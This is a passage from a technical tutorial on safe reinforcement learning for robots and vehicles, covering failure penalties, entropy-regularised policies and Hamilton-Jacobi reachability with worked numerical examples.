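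The same function can also identify the kernel. With a reward of 0 everywhere and any positive penalty, $V_p$ is negative in doomed states and 0 in viable ones, so the kernel is the set where $V_p \ge 0$. This test fails when the reward includes running costs. For the reward in the last row of the table, the threshold that recovers the kernel lies between −4.54 and −4.53, and a fitted value function is unlikely to preserve such a small gap.

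The discount factor can also be too close to 1. In another of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf at 0.2 lengths of the shelf per second. It pays 1 per second until it reaches the far end, and if it drives off the near end it collects 1 per second while falling. The fall lasts one second. Rewards lose weight as $e^{-t/\tau}$, and the formula for continuous time is exact here:

$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-5/\tau}\right)e^{1/\tau} - \tau$$

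For $\tau = 0.25$ seconds, the robot needs a penalty of 27 because it heavily discounts an impact one second away. The required penalty falls to 4.4 for $\tau = 1$ second but rises to 5.4 for $\tau = 10$ seconds, because a larger $\tau$ also gives more weight to the cost of driving to the far end.

### What the theorem assumes

A bounded time to failure is a strong assumption. Most equations of motion are *Lipschitz*, meaning that the rate of change differs between two states by at most a constant times the distance between them. Trajectories from nearby states therefore take time to separate. Take the unstable system $\dot x = x - u$, where the control $u$ lies between −1 and 1 and failure occurs at $x = 2$. At $x = 1$, full control holds the system in place. At 1.001 the system is doomed, but under full control it takes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ seconds to fail, and from 1.000001 it takes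 13.8 seconds. This time grows without limit as the starting state approaches 1, so no $T_f$ covers all the doomed states.

This can make any penalty ineffective. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 per second for $x > 1$ and 0 elsewhere, with $\tau = 1$ second. A system that steps over the border to $x = 1.000001$ earns almost 1 in discounted reward, while a penalty of 1,000 is discounted to only 0.001 by the time it arrives. A larger penalty makes a smaller step optimal.

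Massiani and colleagues write that bounded failure times require dynamics that are not Lipschitz. The braking car is a counterexample, since its equations are Lipschitz, yet every doomed car with a limited top speed crashes within a fixed time. The car's last safe trajectory comes to rest right at the wall, whereas the unstable system at $x = 1$ is still well away from failure. Designers should check where the last safe trajectory ends for their own vehicle rather than rely on whether its equations are Lipschitz.

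Real machines also tend to fail sooner than in their models. In a standard model of walking, a fall can take infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues note that this does not match experience and suggest using a different model near the border. Dividing the state space into finitely many cells, as in the satellite example, also guarantees a finite $T_f$, but it may be very large.

Two other assumptions matter more for this subject. The dynamics must be deterministic, so the theorem does not cover wheel slip. The value function must also be exact. If a formula that uses the same weights for all states approximates it, changing the penalty in doomed states also changes the values of viable states, and it is not known whether any finite penalty then guarantees safety.

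### Charging for failure at every step

Some planners keep the failed robot where it is and charge it a cost $C$ at every later step. Over an endless run this adds up to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a condition on $C$ for deterministic systems in which a doomed state leads to failure within $H$ steps:

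$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

The proof compares the best case for a fatal action, which is $r_{\max}$ per step until failure and then $-C$ per step forever, with the worst case for a safe action, which is $r_{\min}$ per step forever. The published exponent should be $H + 1$ instead of $H$, because the fatal action itself takes a step before the $H$ steps from the doomed state. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 50$, this correction raises the lower bound on $C$ from 193 to 215.

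The corrected single penalty is 2,146, compared with 2,147 in the earlier table. The two differ only because the earlier formula still allows a reward of 1 in the step when failure occurs.

Thomas and colleagues use the lemma in a method that learns a model of the robot's motion and trains the policy partly on short simulated runs, so that many of the crashes it learns from never happen on the robot. To allow for errors in the model, their theory replaces each predicted next state with a set of possible ones and assumes the worst of them:

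$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)}\ \max_{a'}\ \underline{Q}(s',a')$$

If the set $\hat T(s,a)$ always contains the true next state, $\underline{Q}$ never overestimates the value of an action, so it is below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ for every fatal action. If $\underline{Q}$ reaches that threshold for any available action, the action with the highest $\underline{Q}$ is safe.

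The practical version averages over several learned models instead of taking the worst case, which discouraged exploration too much. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the tested version. On simulated hopping, running and walking robots, with 10-step predictions and $\gamma = 0.99$, it earned rewards comparable to those of several methods that learn without a motion model, with far fewer safety violations. These tasks omitted the usual bonus for staying upright, since it would have penalised falls implicitly.

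### Choosing a penalty when the robot can slip

Noise changes what a penalty can achieve. If the noise is bounded, a robot may still have a policy that always avoids failure, and Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to that case. With bell-shaped noise, arbitrarily large slips are possible, so every policy carries some risk near a wall. The penalty then determines how much reward the optimal policy gives up to reduce that risk. At $p = 2.5$, an extra step is worthwhile for the corridor robot if it reduces the probability of failure by at least 40 percentage points. If the designer sets a risk limit above zero, there may be no penalty whose optimal policies all meet the limit and earn the most reward possible within it.

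Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead aim for the lowest achievable probability of failure. Their *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise this probability, for any task rewards within a given range. They bound it using the problem's *diameter* $L$, which describes how long a run can last, and its *controllability* $\kappa$, which describes how much the choice of policy affects the probability of failure.

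The reasoning behind such a bound is short. Suppose that rewards lie between $R_{\min} \le 0$ and $R_{\max} \ge 0$ and that no run lasts longer than $L$ steps on average. A riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})L$ over the safest one. If it also raises the probability of failure by at least $\kappa$, its expected extra penalty is at least $p\kappa$. The safest policy therefore wins whenever

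$$p > (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{L}{\kappa}$$

This argument works only if $\kappa$ is no larger than the smallest non-zero difference in failure probability between the safest policy and any other, in any starting state. If policies may act at random, no positive $\kappa$ meets this condition. A policy that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 differs from the safest one by at most 0.001, and that probability can be arbitrarily small. $L$ also has no upper limit, since a randomised policy can move back and forth for arbitrarily long before finishing. A definition that allows randomised policies therefore does not support the bound.

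When there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the argument works if only deterministic policies are compared. The resulting bound can be very loose. The slippery corridor has eight deterministic policies. The longest expected run is 20 steps, for a robot in cell 2 that keeps turning back towards the middle, and the smallest difference in failure probability is 0.0088. The bound is therefore $20/0.0088 \approx 2{,}280$, although a penalty of 2.5 was enough for the running cost of 1 per step. Part of the gap arises because the bound has to cover every reward in the range.

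Even this repair fails in a continuous space, because a robot can pass a wall a millimetre closer and change its collision risk by only a tiny amount. The 2024 work uses diameter and controllability only to bound the Minmax penalty. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

In practice, the method estimates the penalty from the value function the agent is learning. On a grid with lava, the agent took the short or long way round depending on how noisy its motion was. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, it learned safer policies than the comparison methods. Those methods usually keep an expected cost below a limit such as 25, so they can fail often and still meet their own target.

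*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, August 2026) presents a version with a simpler rule. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. This method needs no new settings and works with any underlying learning algorithm. In experiments, the agent again learned safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks.

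Applying the rule to the corridor without slips shows why it can work. With no penalty, the three cells have values of −1, −2 and −1, and the goal has a value of 0, so the penalty becomes 2. Entering the pit from cell 1 then gives the same return as going to the goal, −3, which becomes the cell's value. The penalty rises to 3 and stays there, above the threshold of 2.

Doomed states can upset this. If we add a cell from which the robot always slides into the pit in one step, its value is $-1 - p$. The rule then replaces $p$ with $p + 1$ in every round, and the penalty grows without limit if the agent keeps updating that cell. This growth is harmless in an exact calculation but may cause problems in a fitted value function. For a vehicle with a long stopping distance, it is worth plotting the penalty during training.

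### Policies that act partly at random

Many learning algorithms reward randomness so that the robot keeps trying new actions. Soft actor-critic, a widely used one, adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the *entropy* of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, at each step. The weight $\alpha$ is the *temperature*. If $q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ with future bonuses included, the optimal policy chooses it with probability

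$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/\alpha}}$$

This is positive for every action. However large the penalty, the policy occasionally takes a fatal one, and the earlier theorem no longer applies.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) therefore use a weaker property in *Viability of Future Actions*. A policy is *δ-safe* if, in every viable state, it gives each action that leaves the kernel a probability of at most δ. They prove that, for any temperature and any δ above zero, the optimal policy is δ-safe whenever the penalty exceeds some finite value. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as desired to the best randomised policy that never leaves the kernel. The theorem covers deterministic motion with finitely many states and actions.

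δ-safety is a promise about single actions in single steps, and it can be weaker than it sounds. A robot that spends 1,000 steps in states with one fatal action each, at δ = 0.001, could still take one of them in up to 63% of runs. The theorem has a more useful consequence for a finished robot. If the penalty is large enough, the most probable action in every viable state is safe, so a robot that always takes that action never leaves the kernel.

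The penalty has to grow with the temperature $\alpha$. A fatal action's probability stays below 0.001 if its value is at least $\alpha \ln 1000 \approx 6.9\alpha$ below the best action's, and discounting multiplies the penalty needed to produce that gap. On a small grid with a cliff, any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature was raised.

When the penalty is large enough, however, the same entropy bonus pushes the robot away from danger. In open space on that grid, the robot can choose between four moves, so the policy's entropy can be as high as $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Beside the cliff only three moves are safe, and the limit falls to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A robot that stays away from the edge therefore collects a larger bonus, and at higher temperatures the policy took a wider path around the cliff.

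This was tested on a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. The pendulum started upright, and its reward increased as it leaned closer to 40 degrees, where its motor could not recover. Leaning beyond 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. At each temperature, 25 policies were trained without noise, then tested with random disturbances added to the most probable action. The percentages below are the average shares of test runs without a failure. The stated disturbance sizes are maximums, on a scale where the motor limit is 2 for the pendulum and 1 for the hopper.

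| Temperature | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 53% | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulum results are clear up to a temperature of 0.9. The policies stood more upright and gave up some reward in exchange for surviving much stronger disturbances. The hopper results varied a great deal between training runs, with standard deviations of up to about 40 percentage points. At high temperatures some hoppers moved forward slowly and others just stood still, which is very robust and useless. (The paper gives the hopper's penalty as 500 in the description and 300 in the list of settings, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.)

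Massiani and colleagues observe in experiments that the policies resist noise, but the theorem does not prove it. They leave open which kinds of noise a given temperature protects against.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on whether the simulator ends a run at failure. If it does, the robot loses all future entropy bonuses, which acts as an extra penalty that grows with the temperature. In the cliff grid, the run continued and the robot kept collecting bonuses at the bottom. A penalty that is large enough in a simulator that ends runs at failure can therefore be too small in one that continues them.

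### Recognising a bad penalty

The clearest sign that the penalty is too small is a rising return combined with shorter runs that end in crashes. The return alone can look like progress, so it helps to plot run length and crash rate next to it. Tasks that give negative reward for time, energy or distance from the goal are the most prone to this problem, because a crash stops the negative reward from accumulating.

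Too large a penalty usually slows learning or makes the robot avoid useful parts of the map. Smoothing makes this worse. Suppose a wide wall has a value of −2,147, from the example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $T_f = 50$, and the approximation blurs values with a standard deviation of 20 cm, as in the earlier smoothing table. At 40 cm from the wall, the blur subtracts about 49 from the value, while task values range from 0 to 10. In the middle of an 80 cm corridor with such walls on both sides, it subtracts 98, so almost anywhere else has a higher value. With a penalty of 82.4, the loss in the same place is about 4, which is still large relative to the task values but lets the goal influence the robot's path.

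Training with squared errors also makes the network mainly fit the exact values of states that the robot should never visit. An error of 1% in a value of −2,147 contributes 461 to the loss, while an error of 1 in a task value contributes 1. Massiani and colleagues mention poor exploration and numerical problems as reasons to choose the smallest penalty that works, even though larger ones are harmless in their theory. Some algorithms start with a low penalty and raise it step by step.

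A simple test is to multiply the penalty by ten and train again. If the crash rate drops sharply, the original penalty was too small. If it stays the same, the penalty is probably not the cause. In the slippery corridor, raising the penalty from 2.5 to 25 leaves the failure rate at 11% because the crashes come from slips. On a real vehicle, the rate can also stay the same because runs start in doomed states or the approximation blurs the border, so the designer has to change the starting states or the approximation. If the crash rate goes up, the larger penalty has probably damaged the fit, and applying the penalty earlier, at the edge of the doomed region, is a better way to strengthen the signal.

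## Computing the worst-case safety margin

A penalty combines safety and the task in one number, so its right size depends on the task's rewards, the time step and the discount factor. A separate value function for safety avoids this. The *safety value function* $U(s)$ is the smallest margin along the future trajectory that the best policy for safety can guarantee. The vehicle can stay out of the failure set forever if $U$ is positive, and has already failed or cannot avoid failing if $U$ is negative. $U$ doesn't depend on task rewards, so it stays valid when the vehicle gets a new task.

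The usual way to compute it is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, named after the type of differential equation that $U$ satisfies.

### From the definition to a recursion

The guarantee has to hold even when wheels slip or the wind blows. The theory collects such effects in a *disturbance* $w$, which can take any value in a known, bounded set, and writes the next state as $s' = f(s,a,w)$. It uses no probabilities. Instead it treats the disturbance as an opponent that sees each action before responding. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, give the standard definition, which in discrete time reads

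$$U(s_0) = \inf_{\beta}\ \sup_{a_0,a_1,\dots}\ \inf_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\beta$ is the opponent's strategy, a rule that turns the actions so far into the next disturbance. (Inf and sup are a minimum and a maximum that need not be reached exactly.)

The recursion follows from splitting off the first step. The smallest margin on a trajectory is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next step on:

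$$\inf_{t\ge 0}\ell(s_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(s_0),\ \inf_{t\ge 1}\ell(s_t)\Big\}$$

No action can change the margin now. From the next state on, the most the vehicle can guarantee is $U(s')$, by definition. The vehicle chooses an action, the opponent responds, and so

$$U(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a \min_w U\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

This is a Bellman equation that takes a minimum where the equation for the task value function takes a sum. Value iteration starts from $U = \ell$, and each sweep extends the lookahead by one step. For example, suppose a robot is forced through three states with margins 10, 5 and −1 and then stays in the last one. The values go from (10, 5, −1) to (5, −1, −1) and then to (−1, −1, −1), where they stop changing, so failure is unavoidable from the first state even though its own margin is 10.

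### Continuous time and the braking car

Most of the theory is in continuous time, where $f$ gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state. During a short time $\Delta t$, $U$ changes along the trajectory by $(\partial U/\partial t + \nabla U\cdot f)\,\Delta t$. If the worst moment of the trajectory is now, $U$ equals the current margin. If the worst moment lies ahead, $U$ stays constant for as long as both sides play their best. The *Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality* combines the two cases:

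$$0 = \min\Big\{\ell(s) - U(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial U}{\partial t} + \max_a\min_w \nabla U\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\},\qquad U(s,T)=\ell(s)$$

In words, the guaranteed margin is never larger than the current one, the vehicle always has an action that keeps the guaranteed margin from falling, and at least one of these two statements holds with equality. $T$ is the end of the period considered. As $T$ grows, $U$ normally stops depending on time and the first term of the sum disappears. $U$ can have kinks where it has no gradient, so mathematicians use *viscosity solutions*, a weaker kind of solution that is still unique.

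For the car driving at a wall, full braking gives the largest distance at every moment, and the distance is smallest when the car stops. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$, this gives

$$U = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

To check that $U$ satisfies the equation, let $b \le a$ be the deceleration the driver chooses. Then $d$ changes at rate $-v$ and $v$ at rate $-b$. The gradient of $U$ is $(1, -v/a)$, so $U$ changes at rate $-v + vb/a$. The best choice is $b = a$, which makes this rate zero. The other term, $\ell - U = v^2/(2a)$, is never negative, so the equation holds.

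At 10 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, $U$ is 2 m when the car is 12 m from the wall and −2 m when it is 8 m away. The negative value means the car would stop 2 m beyond the wall's surface if it could drive through. The zero level, $d = v^2/(2a)$, is the boundary of the viability kernel from the braking example.

$U$ also shows how fast an action uses up the reserve. Coasting at 10 m/s reduces $U$ by 10 m per second, so a car with $U = 2$ must start braking within 0.2 seconds. A safety filter relies on this information.

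### The recursion has false solutions

Suppose a robot is parked 5 m from the nearest obstacle and can only stay there. The recursion becomes $U = \min\{5, U\}$. The correct value is 5, but 3 and −100 also solve it. Akametalu and colleagues note more generally that if all margins lie between −L and L, any constant below −L solves the recursion in every state.

The task Bellman equation has no such false solutions because its discount factor shrinks errors in every sweep, which makes it a *contraction*. Taking minimums and maximums never enlarges an error, but it doesn't shrink one either.

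The true $U$ is the largest of the solutions. A vehicle that always takes the best action under a given solution is guaranteed at least that solution's margin, so no solution can exceed $U$. False solutions therefore underestimate the margin. Starting value iteration from $U=\ell$ avoids them, but it rules out some useful shortcuts. Akametalu and colleagues mention policy iteration, starting from the solution for a similar vehicle, and solving on a coarse grid first. False solutions are harder to avoid with a neural network, which starts from arbitrary weights and introduces new errors throughout training.

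### Discounting moves the border

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with what is now called the *discounted safety Bellman equation*:

$$U_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a\min_w U_\gamma\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}$$

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the run ends immediately, in which case only the current margin counts. If $U_\gamma$ at the next state changes by some amount, the minimum changes by at most that amount and the right-hand side by at most $\gamma$ times that amount, so the equation has exactly one solution. For the parked robot, an initial guess of −100 becomes −89.5 after one sweep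 and eventually converges to 5.

The price is that the zero level moves. In the forced trajectory with margins 10, 5 and −1, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{third state:}\quad & -1\\
\text{second state:}\quad & 0.1\times 5 + 0.9\times(-1) = -0.4\\
\text{first state:}\quad & 0.1\times 10 + 0.9\times(-0.4) = +0.64
\end{aligned}$$

The first state has a positive value, which labels it safe, even though it leads to failure in two steps whatever the robot does. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state's value is −0.83 and the second's is −0.94, so both are correctly labeled unsafe. The first state's value changes sign at $\gamma \approx 0.94$.

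Discounting can overestimate the true margin $U$ but never underestimates it. Putting $U$ into the right-hand side of the discounted equation gives a result of at least $U$, because the equation gives extra weight to the current margin, which is never smaller than $U$. Further sweeps can only raise the values. Discounting can therefore label a doomed state safe, but it never labels a viable state doomed. An undiscounted recursion that has converged to a false solution underestimates $U$ instead, so it can label a viable state doomed.

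The effect on the braking car is large. The next table is for a speed of 10 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² and time steps of 0.05 seconds. It gives the shortest distance to the wall at which $U_\gamma$ labels the car safe, and the speed at which a car starting at that distance hits the wall under full braking.

| Discount factor | Labelled safe from | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.46 m | 6.7 m/s |
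| 0.99 | 8.74 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 0.999 | 9.86 m | 1.2 m/s |
| No discounting | 10 m | 0 |

Fisac and colleagues' equation recovers the true safe set as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so one remedy is to raise $\gamma$ during training. This slows convergence, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ halving an error can take 693 sweeps.

A designer can also enlarge the negative margins. If the failed state in the example has a margin of −10 instead of −1, the first state's value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is −6.65, which gives it the correct label. The true border does not move, because it depends only on the sign of the margin. But the steep drop at the obstacle is hard to fit, just as it is with a large penalty.

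Akametalu and colleagues had tried a different discount a year before. They subtract the largest possible margin $L$ before discounting and add it back afterwards, so that an outcome on a given trajectory is

$$L + \inf_{t\ge 0}\,(\ell(s_t) - L)\,\gamma^{t}$$

Without the subtraction, discounting would shrink a positive margin towards zero, making a distant moment look worse than a near one. This formulation, too, is a contraction and shifts the border. With $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first two states of the example get values of 1.09 and 0.10, so both are labelled safe.

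Raising the threshold can correct for this if the time to failure has a known limit. A state that leads to failure within $T$ steps has a value below $L(1-\gamma^T)$. For $T = 2$ this bound is 1.9, and using it as the threshold rejects both states. The higher threshold also rejects some viable states, and it rejects many when $T$ is large.

### Discounting without moving the border

Two formulations from 2026 keep the border exact. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself. Their main results concern reaching a target, but they note that avoidance works the same way with the roles of minimum and maximum swapped for the control. For avoidance without disturbances, and with one margin check per step, the equation is

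$$W(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \gamma\,\max_a W\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Discounting multiplies a margin by a positive number, so it cannot change the margin's sign. If every trajectory reaches a negative margin, $W$ is negative no matter how heavy the discount is. In the three-state example, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives −0.81, −0.9 and −1, and $\gamma = 0.5$ gives −0.25 for the first state.

El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the equation is a contraction and that its only solution is also the viscosity solution of the matching differential equation. They also prove that the solution of a time-discretised version converges to this solution as the time step shrinks.

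The other formulation turns the safety problem into an ordinary sum of rewards. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, call it a *travel cost*. The running cost $h$ is zero outside a chosen set and negative inside it, and the value function adds it up over time:

$$V(s_0) = \inf_{a(\cdot)}\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,h(s_t,a_t)\,dt$$

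They prove that $V$ is negative exactly where some sequence of actions takes the system into the set before time $T$, and zero everywhere else. For avoidance, the supremum replaces the infimum, and $V$ is meant to be negative only where every sequence of actions leads into the set. This also requires a stronger condition on $h$. For reaching a target, it is enough that some action inside the set has a negative cost, but for avoidance every action there must have one, or the vehicle could enter the failure set and stay there without accumulating any negative cost. Setting $h = \min\{\ell, 0\}$, which equals the margin where it is negative and zero elsewhere, satisfies this condition.

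This is close to the earlier test that identifies the kernel using a penalty and a reward of zero everywhere. The continuous-time proof and the link to the differential equation are new. Because the objective is a discounted sum, standard reinforcement learning algorithms work unchanged.

The next table compares the formulations at $\gamma = 0.9$. Its travel-cost values assume a cost of −1 for every step spent in the failure set.

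| Formulation | Margin 10 | Margin 5 | Margin −1 | Parked, margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Fisac and colleagues | 0.64 | −0.40 | −1 | 5 |
| Akametalu and colleagues | 1.09 | 0.10 | −1 | 5 |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | −0.81 | −0.90 | −1 | 0 |
| Solanki and colleagues | −8.1 | −9 | −10 | 0 |

The last column shows the drawback of the exact formulations. A safe robot gets a value of 0 whether it is 5 m or 5 cm from danger, because discounting over an infinite horizon shrinks any positive margin to zero, and positive margins do not affect the travel cost. The function is therefore flat over the whole viability kernel, so it cannot be used to detect that the robot is approaching the border or to choose a direction of retreat.

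Values just outside the kernel are also small. With a discount rate of 1 per second, a car at 10 m/s that is 1 m short of its stopping distance has a discounted margin of about −0.15 m, compared with −1 m undiscounted. A small fitting error can therefore change whether such a state is labeled safe or unsafe. El-Hajj and colleagues state the test for unsafe states both as $W \le 0$ and as $W < 0$, but only the strict version works over an infinite horizon, because $W \le 0$ then holds for every state. A finite horizon keeps safe values positive, though discounting still shrinks them.

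The experiments are small. El-Hajj and colleagues trained networks on two problems. In one of them, a point mass that can accelerate in either direction had to reach a disc in its position–speed plane. It can do so from everywhere if it has unlimited time, so this problem has no border to test. The other was a car that moves at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1 radian per second and has to avoid a disc with a radius of 0.5 m. The border of the doomed region closely matched one from a conventional grid solver in a plot. On the flat side of that border, however, the position of a plotted zero contour depends on tiny errors in the network. (The listed settings don't quite fit together. A step of 0.1 seconds and a discount rate of 1 per second give a discount factor of 0.905, while the paper lists 0.951.)

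Solanki and colleagues also found that learned values converged towards a numerical solution on a standard benchmark. El-Hajj and colleagues leave disturbances and random motion to future work. They also note that fitting a network between sweeps may destroy the contraction, which is the problem Boyan and Moore encountered with the task value function.

### Allowing for errors in the computed function

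If a computed function is known to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one everywhere, raising the safety threshold from 0 to $\varepsilon$ restores the guarantee that every state above it is viable. For example, if the computed $U$ for the braking car is accurate to 0.5 m, any state with a computed value above 0.5 m is certainly viable, and any state below −0.5 m is certainly doomed. The states in between are undecided, and a car that avoids them gives up at most 1 m of usable distance.

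*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the travel cost. It bounds the learned function's error using the *Bellman residual*, the amount by which the function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. For a contraction, the error is at most the residual divided by $1-\gamma$, so a residual of 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.99$ guarantees an error of at most 0.1. For a point mass with two state variables, an automated theorem prover checked the bound over a whole region instead of at sample points.

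The true travel cost is 0 at every safe state, which limits what such a bound can show. With an error bound of $\varepsilon$, the computed value of a safe state can lie anywhere from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. A threshold must be at $+\varepsilon$ to guarantee that it catches every doomed state, but it then also catches practically every safe state. The method can prove that a state is doomed, but a function with positive values inside the kernel is much more useful for proving that a state is safe.

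### States exactly on the zero level

*Level-set theorems* connect the sign of $U$ to safety. In a July 2026 note, *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues show that several published versions of these theorems lack a necessary condition. The errors affect only states where the value is exactly zero.

In their first counterexample, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 towards an obstacle that is a single point. It can also move sideways at any speed up to 1, while the disturbance pushes it sideways at a speed of exactly 1, either left or right:

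$$\dot x_1 = a + w,\qquad \dot x_2 = 1,\qquad a\in[-1,1],\qquad w\in\{-1,+1\}$$

If the vehicle starts directly in line with the obstacle, it can avoid a collision, even though the differential equation gives a value of 0 and the standard theorem from 2005 implies that the disturbance can force one. The disturbance's push is never zero, so at some moment it must move the vehicle off the line, say to the right. If the vehicle steers right at full speed from then on, the disturbance can at most cancel the steering, so the vehicle stays to the right of the line and passes the obstacle. The value is still 0 because the disturbance can make the miss arbitrarily narrow by switching sides very quickly.

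The missing condition is that, for each state and action, the velocities the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, with no gaps or dents. If the disturbance could also produce every velocity between −1 and 1, it could cancel every steering movement and cause the collision. The condition holds when the disturbance enters the equations linearly and its range is convex, as with wind up to a given strength.

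The other condition is that touching the surface of an obstacle must count as a collision, while touching the edge of a target must not count as reaching it. This is because the disturbance responds to each action, which gives it a slight advantage. Under both conditions, Hirsch and colleagues prove for finite horizons that the safe states are exactly those with a value above zero. A state with a value of zero is therefore unsafe, so a designer who counts a margin of zero as allowed has to change that convention when using this theorem.

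Limits on the available controls can create a similar gap. Suppose a vehicle must stay exactly on a line but can only steer fully left or fully right. It leaves the line immediately, but by switching quickly enough between the two, it can keep the travel cost arbitrarily close to zero. The avoidance version of the travel cost then has a value of 0, which labels the state safe even though every trajectory fails. This gap closes if the velocities available to the vehicle form a convex set.

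Hirsch and colleagues write that these issues should not immediately concern practitioners. An ordinary safety buffer already excludes states on the zero level, and errors in the computed function are usually far larger.

### What the calculation costs

A grid calculation has to consider every combination of action and disturbance in every cell. The grid for the wheeled robot with speed in its state has $10^8$ cells. With nine actions and nine disturbances, each cell has 81 possible next states, so each sweep takes 8.1 billion evaluations. Storing the values at four bytes each takes 400 megabytes. With six state variables at the same resolution, storage takes four terabytes.

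Neural networks avoid the grid, but most of the methods that handle many state variables do not account for the worst-case disturbance. Ganai and colleagues list 14 methods and the largest system each was tested on. Those that assume an adversarial disturbance were tested on at most ten state variables. The methods tested on larger systems, with up to 112 variables including laser range readings, assume either no disturbance or a random one. A value function learned under these assumptions describes what is possible when the vehicle moves as predicted, or what to expect on average, so it is not a worst-case guarantee.

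*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) presents a method that learns from which states a vehicle can reach a goal without a collision. A separate step then certifies the result, either in advance or around the current state during operation. The tests included real drone racing with 12 state variables and simulated highway overtaking with ten.

### When the worst case leaves no safe state

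The corridor robot from the earlier examples moves the wrong way in one move out of ten. A worst-case analysis lets the opponent force the wrong move every time, which can drive the robot into the pit from any cell. All three cells are therefore doomed, and the worst-case value function assigns them the same value. At the actual error rate, however, a robot that always heads for the goal ends up in the pit in 11% of runs from cell 1, 1.2% from cell 2 and 0.12% from cell 3.

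Suppose a disturbance can accelerate the braking car towards the wall by up to $\bar w$. The worst-case stopping distance becomes $v^2/(2(a-\bar w))$. At 10 m/s with 5 m/s² of braking, this is 12.5 m for $\bar w = 1$ m/s², 25 m for 3 m/s² and 100 m for 4.5 m/s². If $\bar w$ exceeds 5 m/s², the disturbance can push even a parked car into the wall from any distance, so the viability kernel is empty.

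Gaussian noise has no bound, so the designer has to choose a cutoff. A bound of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of steps, but in a run of 1,000 steps there is a 93% chance that at least one falls outside it. The safety guarantee doesn't cover such a run, though the run won't necessarily end in a crash. A bound of five standard deviations reduces the 93% to about 0.06%, but the planner then has to allow for much larger disturbances.

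The worst-case computation also assumes that an opponent can choose the most harmful disturbance at every step. If a robot's sideways slip has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, an opponent limited to three standard deviations per step can push the robot 60 cm in 20 steps. Independent random slips would typically add up to about 4.5 cm. Ganai and colleagues say such worst-case solutions may be too conservative, and that random motion is a more reasonable assumption in many settings.

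The disturbance set does not have to be a guess, because measurements can narrow it. In slides on building safe sets from data, Tomlin (2025) presents a method that uses recorded motion to limit the velocities a vehicle could have in each state. From these limits, the method computes a lower bound on how well the vehicle can hold or increase its guaranteed margin. Because this is a lower bound, the resulting safe set lies inside the true one. The slides illustrate repeated tests on the dynamics of an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft between hovering and cruising flight.

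A simplified car example shows how measurements can reduce the worst-case stopping distance. Suppose an engineer has measured a deceleration of 5 m/s² at 10 m/s and knows that it changes by at most 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed. The deceleration must then be at least 4 m/s² at 15 m/s and at least a little over 3 m/s² at walking pace. If it is as low as these limits allow at every speed, the car needs 25.7 m to stop from 15 m/s. If further tests at 5 and 15 m/s also give 5 m/s², this worst-case distance falls to 23.8 m. The actual distance would be 22.5 m if the deceleration were 5 m/s² at every speed.

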